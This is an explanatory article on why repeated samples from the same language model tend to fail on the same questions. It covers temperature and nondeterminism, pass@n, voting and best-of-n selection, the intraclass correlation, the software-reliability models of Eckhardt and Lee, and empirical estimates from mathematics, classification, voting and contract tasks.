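# Correlated errors across repeated samples from the same language model

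## Retries, votes and best-of-n, and the assumption that they are independent

A large language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Developers use this variation by letting a system retry after a failure, by collecting several answers and keeping the most common one, or by generating a batch and keeping the answer that scores best. All three methods assume that an attempt still has a fair chance of being right after an earlier one was wrong. When errors are correlated, an attempt that follows a wrong answer is more likely to be wrong than the model's average error rate would suggest.

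An attempt, or sample, is one complete answer that a model produces for a given input. For a chatbot, it is a single reply. For an agent, a system in which the model also runs tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reads their output, it is the whole run from the task to the final result. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts attempts this way in its software repair tasks, where one attempt covers the entire exchange between the model and its editing tools.

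### How one prompt leads to different answers

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula named the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature setting. Software called the decoder picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the longer text, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

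Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a miniature case, a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the formula gives these probabilities at three temperatures:

| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
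| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, the decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into four segments, with the lengths given in the column for that temperature, and generates a random number. A value of 0.30 falls in the first segment, so the agent looks up the order, while a value of 0.70 falls in the second, so the agent escalates the case. Only the random number differs between the two attempts; the model computes the same probabilities both times. Because the chosen token becomes part of the model's input for the next step, an early difference can lead to quite different outcomes.

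Low temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring token, and high temperatures spread it out. The ranking of the candidates doesn't change, so looking up the order remains the most likely choice at every temperature. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Discarded tokens have zero probability, so an answer that needs one of them cannot appear however often the system tries.

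The random numbers come from an algorithm that computes a fixed sequence from a starting value, the seed. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens. That helps with debugging, but a system that retries with the same prompt and seed gets the same failed answer, so a useful retry needs new random numbers.

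### Why temperature zero is nearly deterministic

The softmax formula divides by zero at T = 0, so software usually treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so a second attempt should produce exactly the same text. With a model hosted on a company's servers, it often does, but users cannot count on it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has warned developers in its documentation that results at a temperature of 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

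The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme case. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the sum is rounded. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server normally processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size varies with traffic, so two identical requests sent a minute apart can get scores that differ in the last digits.

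Such a difference usually changes nothing, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, a tiny shift can swap them, as both Hydari and Iqbal and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explain. When Thinking Machines repeatedly asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero, the answers were identical through his date of birth. Most then continued with "Queens, New York" and a few with "New York City", and the texts diverged from there.

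The variation comes from other people's requests in the same batch, which a user can't see or control. According to Thinking Machines, the ordinary computation of an answer gives the same result every time if the server receives exactly the same batch. They therefore reject, for this computation, the common explanation that results vary because a graphics chip's processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

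Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that its effect on a token's probability is negligible when that probability is close to 0 or 1 and significant in between. A retry at temperature zero can therefore differ from the first attempt, but it is an unreliable way to correct an error. When the model puts nearly all of its probability on a wrong token, rounding will hardly ever change which token it picks.

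Some models do not let the user choose sampling settings such as temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, lists temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepted only a temperature of 1. Developers can still repeat a request to such models, but they cannot use these settings to make the attempts more or less alike.

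### What counts as a failure

A retry is a fresh attempt at the same input by the same model, which does not see its earlier attempts. In revision, by contrast, an agent reads an error message and amends its own work, so the second attempt depends on the first by design. Deciding when to stop retrying requires a checker, or verifier, which is any test, program, person or model that accepts or rejects an attempt. Programmers often use unit tests, which run a piece of code on set inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Formal mathematics has proof checkers, which are programs that confirm each logical step of a proof.

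With a checker that makes no mistakes, a system that may try n times fails only if all n attempts fail. The matching measure of success is coverage, the share of questions on which at least one of n attempts is correct. In programming tasks researchers usually call it pass@n. To estimate it, Brown and colleagues draw a larger number of attempts N on each question, count the correct ones, c, and work out the chance that a random choice of n from the N includes at least one of them:

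pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten attempts of which three are correct, 21 of the 45 pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 for that question is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Coverage is this value averaged over the questions. It is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text a probability above zero would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts, so what matters in practice is the coverage reached with a feasible number.

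Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one. It needs no checker and works best when answers are easy to compare, as numbers are. With only a few votes, the winner depends partly on luck. As the number of votes grows, the result settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often in the long run. If that answer is wrong, adding votes makes an error more likely. Correct answers can be among the votes and still lose. Nitarach (2026) calls this "selection loss" in *Model Capability Dominates*, an account of an entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems.

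Best-of-n selection draws n attempts and returns the one that a checker or scoring model ranks highest. The scoring model is often a reward model, a second model trained to rate answers. Best-of-n fails when the selected answer is wrong, either because no attempt was right or because the scorer ranked a wrong attempt above the right ones. With a flawless scorer, it would fail only when no attempt was right, exactly as retrying with a flawless checker would.

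No selection method can return a correct answer that the model never produced. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is therefore an upper limit on the success rate of retrying, voting and best-of-n selection. A risk model, which calculates how often a system will fail and with what consequences, naturally starts with the chance that every attempt fails, because that is the lowest failure rate any of these methods can have.

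### The independence calculation

Suppose a model fails on 10% of the tasks that a system gives it, and the system allows three attempts with a reliable checker. If the attempts are independent, the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, and the analyst can multiply:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Suppose a system makes up to three attempts at each task, and each attempt has a 0.1 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three attempts fail with probability 0.001, which means about 1,000 failures over a million tasks. If the attempts always fail together, the probability stays at 0.1, so the retries don't help and the system fails on about 100,000 tasks.

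The general rule for three events shows where the two answers part:

P(all three fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × P(third fails, given that the first two failed)

Both calculations use 0.1 as the probability that the first attempt fails. For the probabilities that the second and third attempts fail after the earlier ones have failed, the independence calculation uses 0.1 again, while the pessimistic one uses 1. Setting both of these to 0.5 gives a 0.025 probability that all three attempts fail, which is 25 times the independent figure. A test of single attempts measures only the model's average failure rate, which does not determine these two probabilities. A model that always fails on one tenth of its tasks and never on the rest would get the same score on such a test as a model that fails at random on one attempt in ten.

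The relative gap between the two estimates widens with more attempts. At a 10% failure rate, five attempts all fail with probability 0.00001 if they are independent and 0.1 if they are fully dependent. The gap is also wider for better models. At a 1% failure rate, three attempts all fail one time in a million under independence and one time in a hundred under full dependence. A designer who adds retries to reach a very low failure rate therefore depends most on the independence assumption.

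Voting has the same problem. On a yes-or-no question, three independent attempts that are each right 90% of the time produce a wrong majority with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028. If the three attempts always agree, the probability is still 0.1. The usual justification for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. Nitarach objects that a model with one fixed prompt makes the same systematic mistakes regardless of the seed.

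The assumption is partly true. Each attempt can use new random numbers and is generated without access to the others. Brown and colleagues describe their samples as independent, which is accurate as a description of how they drew them. But every attempt also comes from the same model with the same prompt, so any gap in what the model learned, or misleading phrase in the question, is present each time. Samples drawn independently on each question can therefore have strongly dependent results across many questions. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation. Estimating the risk requires knowing how much a second or third attempt by the same model lowers the chance of failure, which determines where between 0.001 and 0.1 the answer in the example falls.

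Safety engineers met the same problem in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often operators make mistakes in places such as nuclear power plants. An operator who misreads a gauge and later checks the reading returns to the same instrument with the same training, and perhaps with the same mistaken idea of what the plant is doing. Multiplying the two error rates ignores this, because it treats the errors as independent. Treating the second error as certain would go too far the other way, since people do catch their own slips. Analysts rarely had enough records of repeated errors to measure the dependence directly, so they used a graded scale from no dependence to complete dependence. Dependence is easier to measure in language models, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times and count the failures.

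## Independent on one question, dependent across questions

Two models can both fail on 10% of their attempts and still gain different amounts from retries. Model A fails one time in ten on every question, so three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.001. Model B always fails on a tenth of the questions and never on the others, so three attempts at a randomly chosen question all fail with probability 0.1, the same as for one attempt.

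Yet on any single question, each model's attempts are independent. Model A's attempts behave like tosses of one biased coin. Model B's attempts all have the same result, but that result was certain from the start, so the outcome of the first attempt doesn't change the probability that the second succeeds. The models differ only in how their success rates vary from one question to the next. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) compares the same two extremes and shows that two calls per question are enough to tell them apart.

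### A success rate for each question

The usual mathematical model gives each question its own success rate, θ (theta), which is the probability that one attempt succeeds when the model, prompt and sampling settings stay the same. For a fixed question, attempts are independent of each other, which statisticians call conditional independence. The average success rate s is the mean of θ over the questions a system receives, and the average failure rate is q = 1 − s.

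A designer usually wants to know about questions that have not arrived yet. For a randomly chosen question θ is unknown, and attempts that are independent on each fixed question are generally not independent overall, or marginally. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, illustrate this with two coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone chooses the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is

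0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26

Neither coin affects the other, but when the first lands tails, the condition with a 0.6 chance of tails becomes slightly more likely. This raises the second coin's chance of tails from 0.50 to 0.52.

### The correlation between two attempts

To calculate the correlation, score each attempt 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On a question with success rate θ, two attempts both succeed with probability θ². For a randomly chosen question, the probability is therefore the mean of θ². Under marginal independence it would be s². The difference between the two is the covariance of the scores, and it equals the variance of θ:

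covariance = mean of θ² − s² = Var(θ)

A score that is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise has variance s(1 − s). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho):

ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s))

Liu uses this formula for repeated calls to a language model, and so do Bay and Yearick (2026) in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Since a variance cannot be negative, ρ lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for model A, whose success rate is the same on every question, and 1 for model B, whose success rate on each question is either 0 or 1.

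A large ρ requires something close to model B, with some questions on which the model nearly always fails and many on which it nearly always succeeds. A model that fails on 1% of its attempts at half the questions and on 19% at the other half also has an average failure rate of 10%. But its Var(θ) is 0.0081 and its ρ is only 0.09, even though it fails nineteen times as often on one half as on the other. ρ also depends on the mix of questions, and would be 0 if the same model were given questions from only one half.

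The chance that a retry fails follows from the same quantities. On a question with success rate θ, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − θ)². The mean of this over all questions is

P(both fail) = q² + Var(θ) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Dividing by q, the probability that the first attempt fails, gives

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = ρ + (1 − ρ)q

The probability that the retry fails is a weighted average of 1, with weight ρ, and the ordinary failure rate q, with weight 1 − ρ. At q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 it is 0.55, so the retry fails slightly more often than it succeeds.

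The probability that a retry fails after a first failure can never be lower than ρ. If a developer cuts the average failure rate from 10% to 1% and ρ stays at 0.5, a retry after a failure still fails with probability 0.505, so it is hardly more useful than before. However, ρ may change when a model improves, because the improvement may remove mostly hard failures or mostly occasional slips.

Disagreements between attempts provide a simple way to estimate ρ. Liu splits the variance of a single score into two parts:

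s(1 − s) = Var(θ) + mean of θ(1 − θ)

The first part comes from differences between questions and the second from randomness on each question, so ρ is the first part's share of the total. The probability that exactly one of two attempts at a question is right is 2θ(1 − θ), which averages to 2(1 − ρ)s(1 − s) over all questions. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the average is 18% if ρ is 0, 9% if ρ is 0.5 and 0% if ρ is 1. A researcher can therefore estimate ρ by asking each question twice and counting how often exactly one answer is right.

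### From two failures to three

The probability of three failures depends on the whole distribution of θ, not only on q and ρ. A common choice is the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and Bay and Yearick give its intraclass correlation as 1/(α + β + 1). An average failure rate of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.5 require α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. With these values, the model fails on fewer than one attempt in a hundred for about 62% of questions, and on more than half of its attempts for about 8%.

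After k failures in a row on the same question, the next attempt fails with probability

(β + k) / (α + β + k)

The formula works like a running tally that starts with 0.1 failures and 0.9 successes and gains one failure each time. The first attempt fails with probability 0.1/1 = 0.10, the second with probability 1.1/2 = 0.55, and the third with probability 2.1/3 = 0.70. All three fail with probability

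0.10 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.0385

This is 38.5 times the 0.001 that independence would give. The table below shows how many questions out of 10,000 would remain unsolved after each attempt, assuming a checker that makes no mistakes.

| Attempts made | Every question fails a tenth of the time (ρ = 0) | Beta distribution (ρ = 0.5) | A tenth of questions always fail (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
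| 2 | 100 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 385 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 298 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 245 | 1,000 |

The failure probability rises from one attempt to the next because each failure is evidence that the question is hard. Each question's difficulty stays the same, but the first attempt solves most of the easy questions, so those left for the second attempt are harder on average, and those left for the third are harder still. In the beta example, questions that the model fails more than half the time make up 8% of all questions, 57% of those it has failed once and 79% of those it has failed twice. After ten attempts, about 1.3% of the original questions remain unsolved.

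Other distributions with the same q and ρ give different answers. Liu bounds the accuracy of a three-way vote using inequalities that limit the mean of θ³ when s and ρ are known. Applied to failure rates, the same inequalities put the probability of three failures between 0.030 and 0.053 in this example. The lower figure occurs when the model fails 55% of the time on about 18% of questions and never fails on the rest. One failure then shows that the question belongs to the 18%, so a second adds no information, and the third attempt fails with probability 0.55. The higher figure occurs when the model always fails on about 5% of questions and fails 5% of the time on the others. Two failures in a row then almost prove that the question is one the model always fails, and the third attempt fails with probability 0.96.

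An analyst who knows only q and ρ can therefore say that three attempts are 30 to 53 times as likely to all fail as independence implies. The uncertainty grows with more attempts. Five attempts all fail with probability 0.009 in the first of these populations and 0.053 in the second. The analyst needs more than two attempts per question to narrow that range, because pairs of attempts determine only the mean and variance of θ.

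### Eckhardt and Lee's model of redundant software

Reliability engineers worked out this mathematics long before language models. Eckhardt and Lee, at NASA's Langley Research Center, studied N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method was based on a successful practice in hardware, where engineers install duplicate components and treat their failures as independent. With life-critical uses such as flight control in mind, Eckhardt and Lee asked whether a calculation that assumes independence was also valid for programs.

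Their model uses a function they call the intensity of coincident errors, which gives the proportion of programmers in some population whose programs would fail on a given input. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues call it a "difficulty function". It corresponds to 1 − θ, with an input in place of a question and a program in place of an attempt. A finished program always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness in the model comes from the choice of programmer. In a language model it comes from the decoder's random numbers, but the equations are the same.

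Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs chosen at random fail independently only if the intensity is the same for every input, apart from inputs that have no chance of occurring. They consider this unlikely in most applications. They add that anyone who multiplies average failure rates is making this assumption without stating it.

Low failure rates do not make the independence assumption safer. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, at most 10% of programs fail on any one input, and the average failure rate is about 0.0002. Their figures imply a ρ of only about 0.03, but a second program still fails on about 2.9% of the inputs on which the first fails, almost 150 times the average rate. Pushing the failure probability of the majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but takes 17 under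 Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Eckhardt and Lee invented the numbers in that example because they had little data on how often programs fail together. Knight and Leveson then ran an experiment with 27 independently written programs and found that they often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes these shared failures to shared readings of ambiguous specifications and similar ways of designing and reasoning about programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also points to programmers' common training, languages and reference materials. Repeated attempts by one language model have still more in common, since the same trained network produces all of them.

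Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs, and two programs both fail with probability

q_A × q_B + covariance of the two failure rates across inputs

If the questions that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance of their failure rates is negative, and both fail on the same question less often than independence would predict. Retries by one model with fixed settings can't have negative covariance. Both attempts have the same failure rate on each question, so the covariance is the variance of that rate across questions, which is never negative.

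The same equations now serve for programs that language models write. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, asked 14 models for programs that meet three specifications and ran the results on a common set of tests. They measure the benefit of a second program by dividing the average failure rate of single programs by the average rate at which both programs in a pair fail. For two programs from the same population, this ratio equals

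1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)q)

A population with a 10% failure rate would have a ratio of 10 under independence and about 1.8 if ρ were 0.5. Almeida and colleagues conclude that language models make varied programs easy to obtain but do not remove the old problem of correlated failures. In their experiment, θ varies across test inputs for one specification, whereas designing a system that retries whole coding tasks requires knowing how θ varies across tasks.

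### Why a hidden success rate is a reasonable assumption

The existence of a hidden success rate for each question follows from a weaker assumption, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. The theorem applies to exchangeable results, meaning results whose order does not affect their probability. For instance, a failure followed by two successes must be as likely as two successes followed by a failure. If a sequence of successes and failures is exchangeable and could continue indefinitely, it behaves exactly as if a success rate had first been picked at random and every attempt had then succeeded independently at that rate.

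Fresh attempts by the same model at the same prompt fit this description well, since there is no reason for the third to differ systematically from the first. Bay and Yearick start their analysis from the theorem. The theorem guarantees that some hidden rate exists but does not identify its cause. The obvious candidate is the difficulty of the question, but a misleading document that the model reads in every attempt would have the same effect.

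The theorem applies only if the sequence could continue indefinitely. A system that guesses at a four-option question and never repeats an answer must stop after four guesses, so the theorem does not apply even though the guesses are exchangeable, and the correlation between them can be negative. The first guess fails with probability 3/4, the second with probability 2/3 if the first failed, and the third with probability 1/2 if the first two failed, so all three fail with probability 1/4. Three independent guesses would all fail with probability 0.42. The probability is lower without repeats because each failure rules out an option and makes the next guess more likely to succeed.

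### The objection that separate seeds make samples independent

Samples drawn with separate seeds are selected independently, but they can still tend to fail on the same questions. Eckhardt and Lee drew this distinction for programmers who work separately, writing that the independence in their model "refers only to the selection process". Programmers can work entirely separately and still write programs that tend to fail on the same inputs.

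For language models, whether to multiply failure probabilities depends on which probability a designer needs. If a system gives a model the same question a million times, with three attempts each time, multiplying is exactly right, and the share of cases in which all three attempts fail will be close to (1 − θ)³. If the system receives a million different questions, the share will be close to the mean of (1 − θ)³ over those questions. The independence calculation instead cubes the mean failure rate, which gives q³. If the model always fails on a tenth of the questions and never fails on the rest, all three attempts fail on 0.1 of the questions, but the independence calculation gives 0.001.

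The order of these two steps always biases the estimate in the same direction, because the mean of the cubes is at least as large as the cube of the mean (Jensen's inequality). The two are equal only if every question has the same failure rate. Bay and Yearick use this to prove that the independent formula for coverage, 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, is an upper limit that real coverage reaches only when ρ is 0. They call the shortfall a "correlation tax".

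Theoretical work often starts by assuming independence. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) treats separate calls to the same solver as independent by default and drops the assumption later in the paper. One result under this default is that a checker accepts at least one of T attempts with probability 1 − (1 − r)^T, where r is the chance of acceptance in each round. The formula is exact for a single question, but using an r averaged over many questions overestimates how often the system ends with an accepted answer.

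Designers can recover part of the independence calculation by sorting questions into types. Take the earlier model that fails on 1% of attempts at half the questions and 19% at the other half. If the system can recognise which half a question comes from, its designer can multiply within each half and then average:

0.5 × 0.01³ + 0.5 × 0.19³ = 0.0034

This is the correct probability of three failures, more than three times the 0.001 calculated from the overall average. The method works here because success rates do not vary within each half. Real categories, such as subjects or programming languages, contain both easy and hard questions, so some correlation will remain after sorting.

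### What breaks conditional independence

So far, all the correlation has come from differences between questions. Attempts can also be correlated on one fixed question, for instance if a model is having a good or bad session on some server. Bay and Yearick combine the two sources as

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w

where ρ_b comes from differences between questions and ρ_w from dependence on a fixed question. If ρ_b is 0.5 and ρ_w is 0.1, the total is 0.55.

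Bay and Yearick estimate ρ_w from published records of a one-billion-parameter Llama model answering 500 mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. They compare each problem's success rate across the sessions and subtract the variation expected from chance. The estimate is about 0.0007, so the sessions made almost no difference. This supports conditional independence for fresh calls to one model with fixed settings. The result may not carry over to commercial services or agents, which can introduce dependence.

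The simplest example is a cache, which stores the answer to a request and returns it when the same request arrives again. A reused seed has the same effect if the service reproduces its output exactly, as Cohere's is meant to. In both cases the extra attempts are copies of the first, so they cannot correct it. A cache can also spoil a measurement of ρ. Liu deliberately repeated each of three fresh answers three times on 128 problems. The first two calls always agreed because they were copies, which would suggest that further calls could not change the accuracy. But accuracy with more votes differed from that prediction by up to 0.78 percentage points.

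Shared context is harder to notice. Suppose an agent searches for a document before it answers, finds a misleading one 10% of the time, and always answers wrongly when it does. If each of three attempts runs its own independent search, all three get a misleading document with probability 0.001. If the agent searches once and reuses the document, the probability is 0.1. Attempts that continue from the same partly written solution are dependent in the same way. Bay and Yearick note that attempts with a long shared opening are more alike than attempts that diverge early.

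Some causes lie inside the service that runs the language model, where a developer cannot inspect them. Liu lists hidden reuse of the server's state and correlated streams of random numbers among the conditions that may invalidate the statistical model. An update to the language model between two attempts creates a different problem, since it may change the success rate.

The statistical model also doesn't cover attempts made with earlier attempts in context. An agent that reads its failed answer might avoid the error or repeat it, so the correlation between attempts could be positive or negative. The order of the attempts also matters, so they are no longer exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem doesn't give a single success rate for all of them.

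An agent can pass information to its next attempt without any such transcript, for instance by leaving behind altered files or a half-finished database change. Software engineers have studied this kind of dependence in ordinary programs. *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, by Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, describes how a failure can damage a program's internal state and make another failure more likely. In two of the three applications they examined, the outcome of a run depended on one or more earlier runs.

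They model such sequences as a Markov chain, in which each run's failure probability depends on recent outcomes. In the simplest version, it depends only on the last outcome. If a run fails with probability 0.05 after a success and 0.55 after a failure, the long-run failure rate is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 0.1. These figures match the beta example for the first two attempts. After two failures, however, the third attempt fails with probability 0.70 in the beta example but still 0.55 in the Markov chain, because the chain uses only the latest outcome.

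The two kinds of dependence also need different remedies. Restoring a clean copy of the files before each retry can lower the failure probability if leftover state had raised it, but does not change θ if the question itself is hard for the model.

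## How strongly repeated attempts are correlated in practice

To estimate ρ, a researcher needs questions with known answers and at least two fresh attempts at each. Liu ran Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 496 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems in words. The first two attempts at each problem gave these results:

| First two attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
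| Both right | 441 |
| One right, one wrong | 23 |
| Both wrong | 32 |

Of the 992 attempts, 905 were right, so s is 0.912 and q is 0.088. The two attempts disagreed on 23 of the 496 problems, or 4.6%. Since the expected share of such split pairs is 2(1 − ρ)s(1 − s), solving for ρ gives

ρ = 1 − (share of split pairs) / (2s(1 − s)) = 1 − 0.0464 / 0.1600 = 0.71

With independent attempts, about 79 problems would have produced a split pair instead of 23.

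In the table, 64 of the 87 wrong attempts were in pairs where both attempts were wrong. A retry after a failure therefore failed 74% of the time, compared with 8.8% for attempts in general. This estimate is rough because only 55 problems produced any failures. Sampling error alone allows a ρ between about 0.60 and 0.82.

### Estimates from many attempts

With more attempts per question, using the variance of the share of correct attempts on each question as Var(θ) overstates ρ, because the shares also vary by luck. With n attempts per question, dividing this variance by s(1 − s) gives ρ + (1 − ρ)/n on average. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of success on every question, so ρ is 0. In five attempts it will get five right on some questions and three or four on others, and the estimate of ρ will be about 0.2.

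The analysis-of-variance estimator, which Bay and Yearick recommend, corrects for this:

estimated ρ = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W)

W measures how much scores vary between attempts at the same question. B is n times the variance of the observed shares across questions. On average, W is (1 − ρ)s(1 − s) and B is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)s(1 − s), and substituting these values into the formula gives ρ. With two attempts per question, W is half the share of split pairs, so this formula gives almost the same result as the simpler one. If the true ρ is close to 0, the estimate can be slightly negative by chance, in which case Bay and Yearick set it to 0.

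The estimator needs many questions, because ρ compares questions with each other. Nitarach instead calculated a separate correlation for each competition problem, using between 3 and 16 attempts. All 19 values were negative, and Nitarach concluded that sampling at a high temperature had already removed the correlation between errors. However, the formula compares pairs of attempts with a success rate calculated from the same attempts. For any model, it simplifies to −1/(N − 1) when some of the N attempts at a problem are correct and others are incorrect. The values for 8 and 16 attempts, −0.143 and −0.067, are −1/7 and −1/15.

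Other figures in the same report suggest a strong correlation. The main model, gpt-oss-120b, got 69% of its attempts right, so 20 independent attempts at each problem would almost certainly solve all 50 problems. The competition's hosts estimated that 20 attempts by this model would solve only about 45.5 of them.

### Mathematics and yes-or-no questions

Bay and Yearick applied the estimator to records that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem by two of Meta's Llama-3 models. The problems come from GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. The last column of the table is ρ + (1 − ρ)q.

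| Problems and model | Failure rate of one attempt | ρ (95% interval) | Failure rate of a retry after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) | 0.59 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.07 | 0.41 (0.24–0.54) | 0.45 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.86 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.52 | 0.61 (0.54–0.66) | 0.81 |

The 8B model has nearly the same ρ on GSM8K and MATH, but a first failure raises the chance that another attempt will fail from 0.23 to 0.59 on GSM8K and only from 0.73 to 0.86 on MATH, where the model usually fails anyway. The correlation comes almost entirely from differences between problems, since a problem's success rate hardly changes from one session to the next.

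These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to ρ for current models. The figures do show that a large model can have as high a ρ as a small one from the same family.

Liu found a much wider range on yes-or-no questions. Three small open models each answered 8,192 questions from two standard tests. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. At a temperature of 1, the results were:

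| Test and model | Accuracy | ρ | Pairs that disagree | Failure rate of a retry after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Llama 3.1-8B | 78% | 0.56 | 15.2% | 0.65 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 81% | 0.64 | 10.9% | 0.70 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 0.91 | 2.5% | 0.92 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 0.43 | 26.8% | 0.65 |
| QQP, Phi-4-mini | 71% | 0.78 | 8.9% | 0.85 |
| QQP, Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 0.88 | 3.7% | 0.90 |

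The standard error of ρ is at most 0.012 here. Across all of Liu's temperatures, ρ ranges from 0.23 for Llama on QQP at a temperature of 2 to 0.98 for Qwen on QNLI at a temperature of 0.2. In the latter case, the first two answers were both right on 6,869 questions, both wrong on 1,272, and one right and one wrong on 51 (0.6%). When the first answer was wrong, the second was also wrong 98% of the time.

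A low disagreement rate does not by itself mean that ρ is high. A model that is right 99% of the time would disagree with itself on only about 2% of questions even if its attempts were independent. To estimate ρ, a researcher has to know the model's accuracy, s, and compare the disagreement rate with 2s(1 − s), the rate expected from independent attempts.

The format of the answer may partly explain Qwen's high values. A yes-or-no answer can depend on a single token, and if the model gives one option nearly all the probability, nearly every attempt will return it. Two written solutions to a mathematics problem can diverge at many points. Mistakes in the answer key also raise ρ, because a model that consistently answers such a question correctly is marked wrong every time.

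### Newer models on voters and contracts

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked models to predict how real people had voted in three US presidential elections. Each prompt described one survey respondent, including their age, race, education and political views, and each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 84% to 90%.

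Both models were roughly 85% accurate in the 2020 election. Five answers that are not unanimous must split four to one or three to two, which limits how many pairs can disagree. Given those limits and the accuracies, ρ is above 0.98 for Claude and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for Llama.

Claude's figure is partly due to the task. Two people with the same profile can vote for different candidates, so a model that always predicts the more likely vote will be wrong about the same people on every attempt. Retrying cannot correct those errors, and neither could a better model given the same profiles.

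A study of legal documents avoids this problem because the answer depends on a text that the model can read. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten systems whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The main repeated test used 30 questions, each from a different contract, and sent each question three times in each of four request formats. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, disagreed with itself in 10 of 360 pairs of identical requests and was right 76% of the time, which implies a ρ of about 0.92. GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with itself in 25 pairs and was right 81% of the time, which implies about 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.89 to 0.94 for GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

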